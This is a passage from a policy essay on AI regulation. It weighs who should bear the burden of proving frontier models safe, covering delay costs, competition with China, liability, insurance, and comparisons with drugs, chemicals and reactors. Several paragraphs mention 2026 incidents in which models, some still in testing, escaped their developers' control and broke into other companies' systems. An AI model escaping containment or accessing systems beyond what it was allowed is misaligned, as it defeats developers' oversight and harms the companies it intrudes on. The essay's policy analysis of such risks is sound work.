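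Delaying AI could also lead to deaths. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. If he is right, the cures would save a million lives a year, and delaying a model by 90 days would delay them by as long, then about 250,000 more people would die. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about one in 32,000. But if nobody learned anything during the delay, those people would die without any reduction in the risk.

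Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Freedom Bunker reports his estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day delay to each new generation of American models would erase that lead in two to four generations.

Some safety measures protect the lead, however. A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could catch up at once. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January partly to secure its weights, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

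Foreign competition is a reason to doubt that one country's rules would make the world safer, but it isn't evidence that the models are safe. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes two main proposals, to hold back Chinese development or to make a deal with China. Amodei wants both. He would restrict chip exports and seek an agreement to test models before release for risks in hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends). The restrictions may make China less willing to trust such a deal, although an offer to relax them could help secure one.

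Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that the largest developers can afford the lawyers and will write rules that keep others out. His worry is fair, given that Anthropic is drafting legislation. A law that covered only frontier developers would exempt most start-ups but still burden a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. It would harm competition more if it exempted models already on sale, as the American chemicals law of 1976 exempted existing chemicals, because newcomers would have to pass tests that established companies had skipped.

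Le Pogam also asks who will control the regulators. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, former White House staffer Dean Ball calls concerns about catastrophic risk legitimate but doubts the administration can write a good safety standard soon. He says staff at the government's AI testing centre were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the recent crisis.

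An agency without experts would make mistakes under either rule. If developers needed its approval, it might delay safe models or approve dangerous ones it did not understand. If it had to prove a model dangerous before blocking it, it would probably block none.

### How strong is the evidence of catastrophe?

The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argued in 2022 that AI's benefits are certain while experts do not agree that it threatens human existence. He wanted regulators to wait until they knew more. Druzin and colleagues cite a survey from the same year in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, though this does not mean they thought it likely.

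The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, which would give people time to adapt. They also think that concentrating control over AI would create its own dangers, and they have argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates are unreliable, no developer can show that it meets a one-in-100,000 limit, but nobody can show that the risk is negligible either. So the unreliability does not determine who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. They also favour policies that reduce uncertainty, such as incident reporting. Requiring developers to produce evidence would fit that aim, even if developers could sell their models in the meantime.

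The break-ins of 2026 weaken McGinnis's argument for waiting, because models did get out of their developers' control and into other companies' systems. But they are not evidence that a model could kill everyone, so they support a ban based on the risk of extinction less clearly than they support requiring developers to prove they can contain their models.

A drug maker tests its product for a stated condition, but people use general-purpose software such as a chatbot for tax advice, poems and computer code, and no laboratory can test every use. A regulator therefore can't establish that the model behind a chatbot is safe in general, though it can test for a few specific dangers. Customers can also train a model further or connect it to new software, so a developer has to test for the changes customers are likely to make.

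### Partial reversals

Most proposals from late 2026 fall between a presumption of safety and a ban. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* would require any model above a threshold of training and capability to be independently evaluated before launch. Organisations that defend critical infrastructure would get a new model first, and any decision to block a release would be temporary and reversible. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December, would require independent testing before anyone used or deployed a dangerous system, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

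An outside evaluator has little power if the company can ignore the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, whereas Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation in which the government could. But Anthropic's draft bill would let the government act only on an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a federal judge, so the government would still carry the burden of proof, although the developer would supply evidence.

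Amodei's November essay goes further. Mynavi News reports that he wants authorities to be able to stop a company from training or using a model, as well as releasing it, if the model doesn't meet safety standards for its level of capability. This would reverse the burden only if the company had to show that its model meets the standards, rather than the authorities having to show that it doesn't.

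He also proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports much of the plan but doubts that testing and audits would have enough force. He adds that the companies have not given evaluators working inside them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

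Other proposals concern who pays for harm. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed compulsory insurance and strict liability, under which developers would pay for certain harms even if they had been careful. He also wanted courts to award extra damages when a smaller accident showed that a developer had risked an uninsurable disaster. Amodei prefers to keep developers liable only when they fail to take reasonable care. A victim would then have to show what the developer did wrong, often from records that the developer holds.

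| Proposal | Who must produce evidence? | To what standard? | What happens while it is missing? | Who pays for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal above a capability threshold | The developer, above the threshold | The regulator's | Models above the threshold wait | No change |
| Staged release | Mostly the developer, using early results | Whatever the rules require at each stage | Selected users get the model and others wait | No change |
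| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | The victim must show the cause, but not carelessness | The court's usual standard | The model can go on sale once the developer is insured | The developer and its insurer |
| Evaluators who can stop a release | The developer gives access and the evaluator reports | The evaluator's or regulator's | The model waits for the evaluator | No change |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer tests, but the government must prove danger | An imminent risk of disaster | The model can go on sale | No change |
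| Amodei's waiting period | No change | No change | The company waits before using the model to build another | No change |

Staged release is good at finding common problems but can miss failures too rare to appear among the first users. Like the review of new chemicals under the 1976 law, Amodei's waiting period would expire if the agency did nothing, although the agency could extend it.

Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to check a developer's safeguards. But insurers may refuse to take the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies. If no insurer would cover a frontier model, the law would in effect ban it, and insurers would have made that decision instead of scientists or voters.

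### Medicines, chemicals and reactors

The first condition for successfully reversing the burden of proof is a clearly defined product. In this respect, AI is more like chemicals than medicines, although people who want to license AI often compare it with medicines. A solvent, like a model, has many uses that its maker doesn't control. A model's weights are as easy to identify as a drug's formula, but the model's effects depend more on what customers connect it to.

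None of the three comparisons supplies a good test. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent of a drug trial to see whether an AI model causes a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Wasil and colleagues note that American reactors must be designed so that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage, or about one every 4,000 reactor-years. Many were older designs, but the record shows that accidents can happen more often than a calculated limit allows, even in an industry that understands its machines much better than AI developers understand theirs.

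The nuclear comparison is strongest on the question of when a regulator should be able to refuse permission. A reactor needs a licence before it runs, not just before its owner sells electricity. The same rule for AI would have covered the models that, while still in testing, broke into other companies in 2026. The FDA can similarly stop a drug before its first human trial.

Exempting existing products should be less of a problem for AI than it was for chemicals. Developers replace their models so often that a rule for new ones would soon cover most of the market, whereas some chemicals have stayed on sale for decades without adequate tests. Medicines are a better guide to monitoring than chemicals, because drug makers have to report side effects. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor the model's behavior more closely than a drug company can monitor the patients who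 take its drugs.

A nuclear regulator can order a dangerous reactor to shut down, but an AI regulator cannot recall every copy of a model once people have downloaded it to run themselves.
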